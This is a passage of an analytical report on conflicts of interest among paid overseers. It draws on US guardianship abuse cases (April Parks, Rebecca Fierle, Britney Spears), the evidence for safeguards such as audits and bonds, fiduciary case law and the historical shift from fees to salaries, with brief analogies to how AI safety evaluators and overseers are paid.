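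Boyko (2018), speaking for the National Center for State Courts, told a Senate committee that there were an estimated 1.3 million active adult guardianship or conservatorship cases and an estimated $50 billion in assets in adult conservatorships. These figures are usually cited for the size of the system, but both have serious weaknesses.

The first is an extrapolation from the few states that could supply numbers, and such estimates can be uncertain. For an earlier estimate by the same organisation, Uekert and Van Duizend had usable counts of open cases from only three states and the District of Columbia. The rates ranged from 362 to 1,440 per 100,000 adults. Applying the average rate of 664 to the whole country gave 1.5 million cases, but they warned that the true number could be below 1 million or above 3 million. The fall from 1.5 million to 1.3 million therefore does not show that guardianship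 became less common. An adult with both a guardian and a conservator might also count as two cases in some states.

The $50 billion is a minimum and covers only conservatorships. Dividing it by 1.3 million gives about $38,000 per case, but this average means little because many guardians make medical and personal decisions and control no assets. Neither figure measures how much guardians charge or steal.

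Recent evidence suggests the gaps remain. The Civil Court Data Initiative analyses court records from across the country, and its *Understanding Adult Guardianship Through Civil Court Data* describes public information on how courts handle guardianship cases as often limited. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) found that the state had no reliable data on who was under guardianship or who their guardians were.

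The Minnesota auditors also judged oversight inadequate in other ways. Courts relied heavily on outsiders, including the wards themselves, to report problems. In a sample of 62 cases, guardians often missed deadlines for reports and notices but faced few consequences. A pilot scheme for complaints had received 245 in about two years and had a backlog. The state's chief justice agreed with many of the findings but replied that some tasks were not the courts' responsibility under current law and that others would need more money. The auditors did not examine conservatorships, so their report is better evidence about neglect and weak supervision than about overbilling.

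### Three well-known cases

Three cases show different ways a guardian can profit from a ward, though the evidence is stronger in some than in others. April Parks was a private guardian in Las Vegas, and Rebecca Fierle was one in Orlando. The third case involves the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her career and finances for more than a decade.

| Case | Pleas and court orders | Other findings and allegations | Type of failure |
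|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | Pleas equivalent to no contest to exploitation and theft; prison | Reports of poor housing and isolation from relatives | Extraction; possibly neglect through a large caseload |
| Fierle | No-contest plea to neglect of one ward; probation | Auditors found double billing and unreported payments from a hospital | Extraction; neglect, possibly linked to a large caseload |
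| Spears | Court suspended her father, then ended the conservatorship | Allegations of excessive pay and forced work; settled in 2024 | Alleged extraction and prolonging |

### April Parks

Parks often had 50 to 100 wards at a time and controlled their finances, estates and medical decisions (Ferrara, *Ex-guardian sentenced to up to 40 years*). In spring 2016 she moved to Pennsylvania and left dozens of them behind. *Questions surround professional guardian who left Nevada* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2016) cited court records showing that before the move she had paid herself thousands of dollars from wards' accounts without the court's approval. Lawyers and the county's public guardian said they had found repeated double billing.

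A grand jury later indicted Parks on 212 felony charges. According to the Boulder City Review's *Former guardian, partners indicted*, the indictment accused her and her office manager, Mark Simmons, of leading a scheme that stole roughly $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016, partly through fraudulent bills.

This comes to about $3,700 per victim. A relative or clerk who looked at one account might have thought the guardian was merely expensive. The total grew large because Parks had so many wards, and each had little chance of finding out about the others.

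In November 2018, Parks, her husband and Simmons entered pleas equivalent to no contest, which led to convictions without a full admission of guilt. Prosecutors put the overbilling and thefts at more than $550,000, according to the Associated Press's *Ex-Appointed Guardian Admits Exploiting Wards Of The Court* (2018). The indictment listed 150 victims but prosecutors spoke of hundreds, so the exact number is unclear. A second Associated Press story (2018) reported that Parks's former lawyer pleaded guilty to exploitation. A judge sentenced Parks to 16 to 40 years in prison and ordered her to pay almost $560,000 to the victims, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Ex-appointed guardian gets prison in Nevada*.

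Seal and Teaster's *An Argument and a Roadmap for Regulating the Court-Appointed Professional Fiduciary* repeats a New Yorker article's account that Parks kept wards in unacceptable facilities and made it impossible for concerned relatives and friends to contact them. If the article is accurate, her wards suffered neglect as well as theft, and their isolation would have made the theft harder to discover.

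### Rebecca Fierle

Fierle had even more wards. As of July 2019, judges in 13 Florida counties had appointed her to care for about 450 older people, according to Bay News 9's *Watchdog county probe raises questions about Florida guardian* (2019). One person working 2,000 hours a year could give each ward about four and a half hours a year. Fierle had employees, so her wards may have received more, but the comptroller found that she had not told the court about some of the staff who handled wards' affairs.

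Without the court's knowledge, the hospital group AdventHealth also paid her to act for its patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Embattled guardian accused of improperly billing AdventHealth nearly $4M* reports that she billed $3.96 million for 682 patients between January 2009 and June 2019. A court had appointed her guardian of only 210 of them, and the comptroller could not work out what authority she had over the other 472.

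The hospital paid about twice the rate that the court allowed, and some wards paid for the same work again. In one example from ClickOrlando's *Embattled Orlando guardian didn't report $4 million billed to AdventHealth, report finds*, Fierle billed AdventHealth $2,222.64 for services in May 2016. The court later approved $1,192.24 from the ward's assets for the same list of services, without knowing about the first bill, so she could collect about $3,400 in total.

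The clerks could have noticed that Fierle had never asked the court for fees in 204 cases in which she controlled the ward's property, since guardians seldom do such work unpaid. They could also have noticed that some of the invoices in the court's files were addressed to a hospital. AdventHealth had paid her in 117 of the 204 cases.

The hospital's payments created a conflict of interest beyond the double billing. A guardian may have to challenge a hospital that wants to discharge a patient too early or withhold treatment. If the hospital pays the guardian, the arrangement resembles an inspected party paying its inspector, and could make the guardian lenient. This conflict is a reason for concern about Fierle's medical decisions, but it does not show that the payments changed any of them. AdventHealth said it was surprised by the findings and that she had billed it improperly.

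The criminal case concerned Steven Stryker, a 75-year-old ward who died in 2019 after Fierle had put him under a do-not-resuscitate order, although hospital staff said he had told them he wanted to live. In September 2022 the jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial (ClickOrlando, *Mistrial declared in trial of Florida guardian accused of client's abuse, neglect*, 2022). Fierle later pleaded no contest to neglect and received four years' probation (ABC Action News, *Former guardian Rebecca Fierle sentenced to 4 years probation*).

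Her plea did not concern the billing. The comptroller's review of nearly 7,000 invoices provides strong evidence of double billing, but it is an auditor's finding, not a criminal conviction. The plea also does not prove that her caseload caused the neglect, because a guardian with five wards could have made the same decision about Stryker's care.

Florida's auditors found similar conflicts elsewhere. One guardian moved three wards' assets into a trust that her husband ran, and told the court that she no longer had to file annual accounts because she did not control the trust. The one signed agreement in the files let the trust keep whatever was left when the ward died, so her husband's organisation stood to gain more if she spent less on that ward.

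### Britney Spears

The Britney Spears case is the closest match to output-based pay for an AI overseer, because people with authority over her earned money from her work. In 2008 a Los Angeles court placed her under a conservatorship after she had twice been hospitalized for psychiatric care. The court put her father, James Spears, in charge of her personal affairs, and he managed her money with a lawyer, Andrew Wallet. She kept recording and touring, and performed regularly in Las Vegas from 2013 to 2017.

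The court approved pay for her father of about $16,000 a month, plus a share of the income from some of her work. His share of the Las Vegas shows was 1.5 per cent of gross revenue, or $7,500 on a show that took in $500,000. He gained from each extra show, while she did the work and bore the strain. As economic theory predicts, a share of her income gave him an incentive to overwork her. In 2018, Wallet asked the court to see the conservatorship as a "hybrid business model" and requested $426,000 a year.

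The pay Spears's father received does not prove that he harmed her. He said the conservatorship had rescued her from financial ruin, and her estate grew to about $60 million. A manager with no power over her might have earned a larger commission, but a performer can normally dismiss a manager or refuse a tour, and Spears said she could do neither.

In 2016, Spears told a court investigator that she wanted the conservatorship to end and complained that she did the work while everyone around her was on her payroll, The New York Times reported in June 2021. The investigator concluded that the conservatorship should continue for the time being, citing her complicated finances, her vulnerability to undue influence and drug problems. In June 2021 Spears, whose estate was paying the lawyers on both sides, told the court that others had forced her to perform and take medication, and that she had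 not known she could petition to end the arrangement.

In July 2021 the judge let Spears choose her own lawyer, then suspended her father in September and ended the conservatorship in November. Her new lawyer accused her father of taking more than $6 million from the estate and of other misconduct, which he denied. They settled the remaining dispute in April 2024 without publishing the terms, so no court decided whether he had taken too much or had kept the conservatorship going for his own benefit.

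The evidence that anyone deliberately prolonged the conservatorship is therefore circumstantial. Several people who could have pressed to end it earned money while it lasted, but they may have sincerely believed that she still needed it. In the mock negotiation that Moore and colleagues ran in Pittsburgh, agents with far less at stake believed their own biased valuations.

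## Which guardianship safeguards have evidence behind them

Courts and legislatures have used audits, bonds, lawyers, licences and limits on pay to try to prevent abuse by guardians. Programmes that publish results mostly count the problems they find, which doesn't show whether they reduce abuse. The count depends not only on how much guardians steal, but also on how hard auditors look and how well guardians hide theft in their receipts.

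### Audits of guardians' accounts

Minnesota has one of the most thorough audit programmes. Boyko, who had managed it since 2012, wrote in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that before it began, staff in some counties did little more than check that the figures in a conservator's account added up. Conservators must now enter every transaction in a state online system, and a central team compares the entries with bank statements, cancelled cheques and receipts. The team audits every first annual account, and later accounts above $10,000 at regular intervals, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Audit Programs*.

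Between January and October 2016, 17 per cent of audits found no problems, 48 per cent found minor mistakes, and 23 per cent found more serious bookkeeping errors but no sign of loss. The remaining 12 per cent raised concerns that the ward had lost money or that the conservator had misused it. One ward's money, for example, had paid for a pickup truck with expensive accessories, although the ward lived in a nursing home and had no driving licence.

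The audits can only raise a concern, and a judge decides what to do about it. *Conservator Exploitation in Minnesota* (Uekert, Pogach and colleagues, 2018) followed 139 audits from 2012 to 2015 that had raised a concern of loss. It counted a case as exploitation if it led to criminal charges, a judge's finding of loss, an order to repay or an actual repayment. Only 31 cases met this standard. In 22 of the others, the ward died before the hearing or shortly afterwards and the court closed the case without finding a loss. In another 11, the court never scheduled a hearing, although the ward was still alive.

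Some of the remaining conservators probably had an innocent explanation, such as poor record-keeping. But few of those who did exploit a ward faced prosecution, and only one conservator in the 139 cases was convicted. The National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation* found a similar pattern in press reports. Prosecutors filed charges in nine of 27 cases and won convictions in three.

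If 12 per cent of thorough audits raise a concern and 31 of every 139 concerns are confirmed, we can roughly estimate that just under 3 per cent of these audits lead to confirmed exploitation. The two figures come from different years, and the true rate could be higher because the courts never resolved some of the concerns. The estimate also comes from conservators who knew that someone would check their accounts.

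Audit letters have often prompted conservators to repay money, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota's Conservator Auditing Program Earns National Award Recognition*. This benefits wards, who could seldom have recovered the money themselves.

However, a thorough audit takes eight hours on average, and Minnesota's conservators filed 5,575 accounts in 2015. Auditing all of them would have taken about 45,000 hours, or a year's work for 22 people, but the programme had seven full-time auditors and three part-time ones. *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to find the worst accounts automatically, using ten warning signs such as round sums and spending on restaurants. On new data, the warning signs picked out accounts with more problems but could not reliably separate possible losses from bad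 bookkeeping. The data came from the system's first months and contained many errors. Current AI models might do better, since they can also read the receipts and bank statements.

### Palm Beach and Texas

The clerk's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, has a much smaller team of four, including the inspector general, for about 3,000 open guardianships and more than $1 billion in assets. The team also audits the clerk's own office. In the year to September 2025, it carried out 34 basic checks of guardians' reports and issued three reports on more detailed audits, according to the Palm Beach County Clerk of the Circuit Court & Comptroller's *Annual Report* (2026). It questioned $515,305 in its guardianship work that year. This total includes spending that guardians could not prove and assets they had misreported, so it does not show how much was stolen or recovered.

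The previous year, the office carried out 392 basic checks, but its guardianship audits identified no questionable money. Its other work, which included investigating complaints about professional guardians, identified about $511,000. One year is weak evidence, but following up complaints may have been more productive than checking many reports for completeness.

The office describes deterrence as the programme's greatest strength, but its figures don't measure how much abuse it deters. An undated summary by the Family Caregiver Alliance counts more than 800 cases audited or investigated since 2010 and $4.4 million in missing assets, fraud and spending without proof. The office referred 45 cases to the police and other agencies, which led to two arrests, so a dishonest guardian who knew these numbers might not be deterred much.

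Texas reviews far more cases but examines most of them less closely. State staff visit local courts and check whether guardians have filed the required reports. In the 2025 financial year they reviewed 7,590 cases, according to the Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report*. They recommended closing 2,921 of these and found that 474 wards had died. About 34 per cent of the active cases lacked at least one required report.

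Missing reports make theft easier to hide, but they don't prove that it happened. The programme had also done little to look for theft directly. *The Guardianship Program at the Office of Court Administration* (2024), by the Texas State Auditor's Office, found that staff had carried out only one in-depth financial review since the programme began in the 2020 financial year. In two years, staff had reported 387 cases of possible abuse or other concerns to the courts, but they had not gone back to any of the 240 counties they had reviewed.

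The programme has since returned to 22 of the worst counties and found that compliance had improved by 11 per cent on average. This is a rare before-and-after result, but it probably overstates the programme's effect. Some counties probably ranked among the worst partly because of a bad year or a temporary staff shortage, and would have tended to improve anyway. There was no comparison with similar counties outside the programme. Even after the improvement, 35 per cent of active cases in the 22 counties still lacked a required report.

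| Programme | What staff check | Problems found | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Every transaction in the accounts they audit | Concern of loss in 12% of audits (January to October 2016) | Exploitation confirmed in 31 of 139 earlier concerns; some money repaid |
| Palm Beach County | Selected reports and complaints | $515,305 questioned in 2025 | 45 referrals and two arrests since 2010 |
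| Texas | Mostly whether guardians filed reports | Reports missing in 34% of active cases in 2025 | 11% average improvement in 22 counties |

Texas now plans to give each auditor a permanent territory, so that auditors and local courts get to know each other. This may help them spot problems faster, but long relationships can also make auditors lenient. New Mexico was more cautious about independence and had the State Auditor examine conservators' accounts, because auditors employed by the courts would have been checking people the courts had appointed.

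A state could test whether audits reduce abuse by choosing guardians at random for early audits, then examining everyone's accounts a few years later. Minnesota cannot make this comparison with its current system because it audits every conservator's first account. A state that can afford to audit only some guardians could run this test at little extra cost by choosing them at random.

### Bonds and blocked accounts

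A bond is a guarantee that a guardian buys from an insurance company, often with the ward's money. If the guardian causes a loss, the company repays the ward's estate and then tries to recover the money from the guardian. This helps most when the guardian has already spent the money, as with the Colorado accountant who repaid almost none of what he owed. An insurer may also refuse to cover an applicant with serious debts, which gives the court a second assessment of the applicant.

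A bond pays out only if someone discovers the loss and proves it, so it is worth little without an audit or a persistent relative. It may also exclude much of the estate. In 2015, Minnesota's conservators controlled $909 million, but only $597 million counted as bondable, and the rest was real estate. Courts can also waive the bond, and had done so in about 10 per cent of the cases that Texas reviewed in 2025.

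A blocked account prevents losses instead of repaying them. The bank releases money only with a court order, so if $450,000 of a ward's $500,000 is blocked, the guardian can misuse at most $50,000 without deceiving a judge or the bank. But a ward who suddenly needs a wheelchair may have to wait for a hearing, so blocked accounts suit savings better than money for daily expenses.

No one has measured either safeguard's effect on abuse in a way comparable to a trial. Counting bond claims would not measure it, because a court that never looks for losses will have few claims.

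### Lawyers for wards

A lawyer can object to an unnecessary guardianship or an excessive bill when the ward cannot. Nevada began requiring a lawyer for every ward after a series of scandals. The state's court administrator reported positive results from its reforms, but Nevada also tightened its rules on accounts and set up a permanent commission around the same time. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the guardianship caseload fell sharply because the court closed inactive cases, not because wards had lawyers.

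Many wards have a lawyer only at the beginning. In Minnesota, the court must appoint one for the first hearing unless the person hires their own or declines. *Adult Guardianship Monitoring* (Robinson, Trescher and Hamilton, 2021) surveyed more than 500 guardians, judges and others, and found that the original lawyer seldom stayed on after the court appointed a guardian. Most responses came from a handful of states, so the survey may not describe the whole country. A lawyer who leaves at that point cannot challenge the guardian's bills, because the guardian has not yet sent any.

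A lawyer who is paid from the ward's estate for as long as the guardianship lasts has some reason not to end it. A salaried legal aid lawyer would not have this conflict, but might have too many clients to read every account.

### Licensing

Thirteen states license or certify professional guardians (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023, *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations*). These states have a procedure for handling complaints and can discipline guardians. Minnesota does not require a license or certification, and its Office of the Legislative Auditor found that guardians there did not have to complete any training.

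Comparing complaints between states would not show whether licensing works. A state with a licensing board gives people somewhere to complain, so it may record more complaints even if its guardians behave better. Licensing also usually doesn't apply to relatives, who manage most conservatorships in Minnesota.

Wards may not be protected even when their guardian loses his licence. One Texas guardian lost his licence after failing to pay a ward's nursing home bills, and all his cases went to his wife, who ran her own guardianship business. The state later refused to renew her licence too and fined her $25,500.

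### Limits on guardians' fees

Many courts set hourly rates or fee schedules for guardians. A schedule helps judges notice unusual charges, but an hourly rate limits only the price of each hour, so someone still has to check whether the work was necessary.

Some rules set a guardian's pay as a percentage. The audit form that the Texas Office of Court Administration used in 2020 calculates a guardian's commission as 5 per cent of the ward's gross income plus 5 per cent of the ward's expenses. If a ward receives $40,000 a year and spends $30,000, the guardian earns $3,500. This formula discourages hoarding, because the guardian earns less when the ward spends less. But it also rewards unnecessary spending, because a $10,000 purchase earns the guardian another $500.

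Federal agencies cap the fees of people who manage benefits for someone else. The Department of Veterans Affairs allows at most 4 per cent of the benefits it pays in a year, so someone who manages $2,000 a month for a veteran can earn up to $80 a month. Social Security lets approved organisations keep up to 10 per cent of a monthly payment, subject to a dollar limit that is often lower. Relatives and other individuals who manage these payments usually receive no fee.

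These caps work much like a flat fee, so they should prevent most overbilling but encourage managers to take on more people. They also don't prevent theft of the remaining 96 per cent. These are predictions based on how the caps work, and testing them would require comparing losses under different fee rules.

Low fees can leave poor wards without a guardian. In Minnesota, a county may pay when the ward cannot, but the president of the state's guardianship association told the Star Tribune that professional guardians often earn "peanuts" for such work. Her members would benefit from higher fees, but some places do have too few guardians. When courts in Ohio removed about 400 wards from a guardian who had stolen from some of them, they had trouble finding replacements. A judge who expects trouble finding a replacement may hesitate to remove a bad guardian.

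### Salaried guardians

Public agencies and non-profit organisations can pay guardians a salary, so the guardian gains nothing personally from an extra visit or a larger estate, though the employer may still depend on fees. Access to public guardians is often limited. Minnesota's public guardianship, for example, covers only certain adults with developmental disabilities. It had about 850 wards in 2024, compared with an estimated 30,400 adults under private guardianship.

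New York's Guardianship Project is a non-profit example. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, started it in 2005. Lawyers, social workers and financial staff shared responsibility for each ward. In an early evaluation, Vera estimated that the project had saved Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, about $2.5 million across 111 clients. Much of the savings came from helping people live at home instead of in hospitals and nursing homes.

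The savings come to about $22,500 per client, which suggests that the project could save the public money while giving clients more freedom. But Vera was evaluating its own project, and the estimate depends on where clients would have lived otherwise. The estimate also measures only spending on care, so it cannot show whether salaried guardians steal less or neglect fewer people than guardians who charge by the hour.

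Paying guardians a salary does not prevent theft, as the case of the California public guardian's office showed. But an employer can at least supervise its staff and repay the victims, while a guardian who works alone may have no money left to return. The Star Tribune reported that auditors in Minnesota found an employee of Lutheran Social Service had allegedly taken $4,230 from a ward, and that the organisation returned the money.

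### Coogan laws for child performers

Parents who manage a child performer have a conflict like the one in the Britney Spears case, because they control the child's work and can live on the income. Jackie Coogan, a film star of the 1920s, discovered as an adult that his mother and stepfather had spent most of his earnings. California responded in 1939 with the first Coogan law. Under the current version, employers must pay 15 per cent of a child's gross earnings directly into a trust account, where the money must normally stay until the child turns 18. New York and several other states have similar laws.

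If a child earns $200,000, the Coogan account receives $30,000. The other $170,000 also belongs to the child under California law, but the parents control it while the child is a minor. A parent who also takes a 10 per cent management commission earns $20,000, the same as without the account. Coogan laws therefore limit how much a parent can take but hardly reduce the incentive to overwork the child, so separate rules on working hours and schooling have to prevent overwork.

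The law's main strength is that the employer makes the deposit, so it does not rely on the parents' honesty. Some parents never open an account. In California, the employer then sends the money to the Entertainment Community Fund, a charity that holds it until the performer claims it. This unclaimed money is evidence that some families do not follow the rules. But because it comes only from employers who did, we can't use it to estimate how often employers pay the parents everything, which the child may not discover for years.

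When parents film their children for online video and collect the advertising revenue, there is no independent employer, so the parents have to pay the money into the trust themselves. Illinois has required this since July 2024 and lets children sue if their parents don't. Suing one's own parents years later is a much weaker safeguard than a deposit by a film studio.

### Safeguards with measured results

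Only a few of these safeguards have measured results, and these vary in quality. Minnesota's audits have the best record, because researchers followed them to confirmed losses and the audits led to repayments. Palm Beach County has counts of questioned money and referrals. Texas has measured an improvement in paperwork, and New York's Guardianship Project has an estimate of public savings. None of these results shows how much abuse a safeguard prevented.

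The case for bonds, blocked accounts, lawyers for wards, licensing, fee limits and Coogan accounts rests mainly on plausibility. Blocked accounts and Coogan accounts need much less evidence than licensing. A blocked account works as long as the bank follows the court's order, and a Coogan account works as long as the employer makes the deposit, but licensing has to change how guardians behave when nobody is watching.

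## Legal rules on what an overseer may earn

Courts limited what fiduciaries may earn long before anyone tried to count cases of abuse. Trustees, who manage property for someone else, are fiduciaries, as are guardians, company directors and solicitors. The no-conflict rule bars fiduciaries from positions where their own interest may conflict with their duty. The no-profit rule bars them from keeping unauthorised gains made through their position. Lord Upjohn, a judge in *Phipps v Boardman*, described the no-profit rule as part of the no-conflict rule. A trustee who buys a house from the trust breaks the no-conflict rule even if the house later loses value. Under the no-profit rule, a trustee who learns from the trust's papers that a company is undervalued and buys its shares may have to hand over the profit, even if the trust never wanted the shares.

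### Honest fiduciaries who lost their gains

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease on the profits of a market for the benefit of a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, because the lease gave him no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, and a child could not make a binding promise to pay. The trustee then took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor ordered him to transfer the lease to the child, along with the profits he had made since the renewal.

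The trustee could prove that the landlord had refused to renew the lease for the beneficiary, and the Lord Chancellor did not accuse him of fraud. He conceded that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he expected that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could take them after a refusal. Even when a court can confirm the refusal, it can seldom learn how hard the trustee tried to change the landlord's mind. A trustee who stands to gain £1,000 from a refusal has a reason to argue badly. The rule takes away that gain, whether or not the trustee gave in to the temptation.

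The House of Lords applied the same principle to two more sympathetic defendants in *Phipps v Boardman* (1966). Thomas Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. He and Tom Phipps, a beneficiary of the trust, believed that whoever controlled the company could raise the value of its shares by selling assets. One of the trustees, an accountant named Fox, said he would not consider buying more shares for the trust under any circumstances. Boardman and Phipps therefore offered to buy them with their own money. They told Fox, who later testified that he had been "only too glad", and wrote to a second trustee. The third trustee was over 80 and senile.

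The plan worked, and according to a summary of *Boardman v Phipps*, the trust gained £47,000 and the two men made £75,000. But they had not obtained fully informed consent from all the beneficiaries. Tom's brother John, who was entitled to five eighteenths of the estate, sued for that fraction of their profit, or about £20,800. He won in all three courts, although two of the five judges in the House of Lords disagreed. The courts still allowed Boardman generous pay for his work.

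Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, considers this result perverse. The trust would have been worse off if Boardman and Phipps had done nothing, and the next solicitor who sees a similar opportunity may well do nothing. He also points out that the rule can deter dishonest fiduciaries too little. Suppose a trustee makes $100,000 from a secret deal and has a 20 per cent chance of being found out. If the only penalty is to return the gain, the trustee keeps $80,000 on average, while an honest trustee who discloses the deal can expect to keep nothing.

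### Fees, consent and court approval

The no-profit rule allows authorised pay. English law traditionally required trustees to work unpaid, because their fees would reduce what the beneficiary received. American courts abandoned the rule against pay and allow reasonable fees. Langbein attributes the change to the kind of property that trusts came to hold. A family friend could look after land with little skill or effort, but a portfolio of shares and bonds needed professional managers, who expected to be paid. The law accepted this conflict of interest to get better trustees, and tried to control the size of the fee instead.

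A trustee can also get permission for a particular gain. The person who creates the trust can authorise it in advance, for example by naming a son as trustee even though he will inherit whatever his mother does not spend. A beneficiary can consent, but only if they know the important facts, and the terms must be fair if the trustee has an opposing interest. A court can approve a transaction beforehand if it is in the beneficiary's best interest. Court approval protects people who cannot consent, such as young children, but it costs money, makes private business public, and may take so long that a buyer loses interest.

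Legislatures have exempted whole classes of transactions from the rule against self-dealing. *Trusting Trustees* (Leslie, 2005) reports that most US states had come to let trustees invest a trust's money in funds that the trustee or a related company ran. Many of these states let the trustee collect fees in both roles without telling the beneficiaries. New York's bankers lobbied for the change, arguing that they needed it to compete with banks elsewhere. It passed despite an official's warning that it could erode the historic rule. The organisations that would collect the fees had far more reason to lobby for the change than any single beneficiary had to oppose it.

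It is less clear who could consent to an AI overseer's profits. A developer's board can agree to pay its safety staff in shares, but it cannot consent for people outside the company whom a lenient decision might harm. Those people are in roughly the same position as a trust's unborn beneficiaries, for whom a court or another independent body has to decide.

### Whether courts should allow fair but conflicted deals

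Under the strict form of the no-conflict rule, called the no-further-inquiry rule, a beneficiary can undo a trustee's purchase of trust property even if the deal was fair. Langbein would have courts still presume that the deal was improper, but would let the trustee defend it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

He gives several examples of how the strict rule can hurt honest people. In New York, executors received an offer of more than the appraised value for a building. One of them, Ely, wanted to hold out for a higher bid from the Woolworth chain. The others agreed only after he promised to buy the building himself at the price already offered if the plan failed. It failed, and Ely had to buy. Years later, some of the beneficiaries had the sale undone, although the judge had no doubt that Ely had acted in good faith and paid a fair price. In Illinois,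 a landowner died 15 days before planting season. Her trustee, who already farmed the land as her tenant, renewed his own lease for a year because it was hard to find a new tenant in time. A court made him hand over the profit on his crop.

Langbein argues that the strict rule made sense two centuries ago, when the courts that supervised trusts were very bad at establishing facts. Modern courts can demand documents and cross-examine witnesses, and professional trustees keep detailed records. Company law began with the same strict rule and dropped it. A director who wants to do business with the company must disclose the conflict, the directors without one decide, and the terms must be fair to the company. Many other service providers face no ban. A dentist who says that a patient needs a gold crown also sells the crown. The law could require a second dentist to fit it, but patients would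 pay for two visits to prevent a fairly small amount of fraud.

Leslie replied that trusts lack the protections that make a softer rule workable in companies. Shareholders can sell their shares, but beneficiaries usually cannot leave the trust, and they may be children or know little about finance. A trust often has only one trustee, so no one without a conflict can approve the deal. She also argued that a flat ban supports a moral norm. If courts treated loyalty as a negotiable term, trustees would test how much they could get away with, and abuse would increase, at least at the margins.

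In one of her cases, a Minnesota trust company bought bonds slightly below face value through its own bond department and sold them to a trust at face value. It sent reports twice a year but never made clear that it owned the seller, and the beneficiaries did not object until about 22 years after the trust began. The trust document let the bond department earn its usual commissions, but the court made the company pay for the trust's losses because the document did not clearly permit the company to sell its own bonds to the trust.

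Neither Langbein nor Leslie measured how many good or bad deals the strict rule prevents. Reported cases cannot show this, because a trustee who obeys the rule and declines a deal leaves nothing to litigate. According to JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest*, the model US law on powers of attorney now follows a standard like Langbein's, so an agent who acts carefully and in the owner's best interest is not liable merely for benefiting too. Researchers may eventually be able to compare states before and after they adopted the model law.

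Langbein does not think trustees can generally look after their own interests. *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (Advisor Perspectives, 2019) describes a 2019 talk in which he discussed how people routinely compromise the core principles of trust law and how to prevent abuse.

His proposal is weak for AI oversight because it relies on courts to find the facts. Cross-examination can expose a trustee who lied about the price of a building, but it is much less useful against someone who sincerely misjudged a risk. The agents in the Pittsburgh negotiation believed valuations that were millions of dollars off. An executive who approved a dangerous model could truthfully testify to having thought it safe, and might have expert opinions to support the decision. A building usually has a market price, but the risk that a new model will help someone build a weapon does not. Under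 a strict rule, courts would not need to reconstruct such judgements afterwards, but the rule would also exclude many of the people who know the most about AI, a field where specialists are scarce.

### Judges with a stake in convictions

The US Supreme Court took a strict view of officials who earn money from their own decisions in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The mayor of a village near Cincinnati, who also tried Prohibition cases, convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs, which he would not have received for an acquittal. Over about seven months, such payments brought him almost $700 on top of his salary. The village also kept part of the fines.

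The court overturned Tumey's conviction even though the evidence against him was strong and it had not found that the mayor was biased. It asked whether the arrangement offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to be unfair to the defendant. The state could not defend the arrangement by arguing that a man of the highest honour would resist, because the test concerned the average judge. The National Academies take a similar view, that a conflict exists from the day someone accepts the pay.

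*Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972) extended the principle to a mayor who received no share of the fines. The mayor fined Ward $50 for each of two traffic offences. He was responsible for the Ohio village's finances, and his court provided 37 to 51 per cent of the village's revenue each year between 1964 and 1968. The Supreme Court held that a mayor with such duties might be tempted to convict people to maintain the village's income. It also held that Ward was entitled to an impartial judge at his first trial, even though he could get a new trial before another judge.

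The court allowed some links between fines and public money. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), it had upheld a conviction by a mayor who earned a fixed salary and was only one of five members of a city commission. A professional manager ran the city, so the mayor had little responsibility for its budget.

These cases interpret the constitutional right to a fair trial and do not bind private companies. Their reasoning, particularly in *Ward*, is still useful for AI. A safety director on a fixed salary has no commission to lose, but one who must also meet a revenue target is in much the same position as Monroeville's mayor. The court's answer about a second trial is also relevant, since an outside review after release cannot undo harm already done. But the opinions do not show how often such mayors convicted innocent people, because the court did not need to find out. The court also set a deliberately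 low bar for disqualifying judges, who can take away people's freedom and whom a state can replace fairly easily with someone impartial.

### The American move from fees to salaries

The kind of pay that Tumey challenged was normal for much of American history. The legal historian Nicholas Parrillo describes its rise and fall in *Against the Profit Motive* (2013). Prosecutors earned a fee for each conviction, tax investigators took a percentage of the evaded taxes they uncovered, and clerks charged for the documents they issued. Between the late eighteenth century and 1940, legislatures replaced most of these payments with salaries.

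Parrillo distinguishes fees for services that people wanted from bounties for imposing something they did not want. Fees let a government with little tax revenue staff its offices, and the people who used a service paid for it. Officials also had a reason to be prompt and helpful, because they earned more by serving more people. Bounties got officials to enforce laws that they might otherwise have ignored out of sympathy for their neighbours. For example, an investigator on commission had a financial reason to search for a rich man's hidden bonds, which a salaried tax assessor lacked.

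Both kinds of payment eventually caused trouble. Officials who depended on fees came to treat applicants as customers and were too lenient with them. A court clerk who earned a fee for each new citizen, for example, had little reason to check carefully whether an immigrant met the requirements. Bounties made officials too aggressive. Prosecutors had a reason to bring trivial cases, and customs officers could share in huge penalties for minor errors. In 1873 the trading firm Phelps Dodge paid about $271,000 to settle accusations over its import declarations, although the duties in dispute were a tiny fraction of that. Congress abolished the customs officers' share the following year and put federal prosecutors on salaries in 1896.

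Parrillo argues that bounties ended because they destroyed trust. A modern state needs most people to obey the law without being forced, and they are less willing to do so if they think officials are after their money. This agrees with Landes and Posner's prediction that private enforcers would enforce too much, but it adds a harm that their model leaves out, the loss of trust. Developers might likewise stop volunteering information to an AI evaluator paid for each fault.

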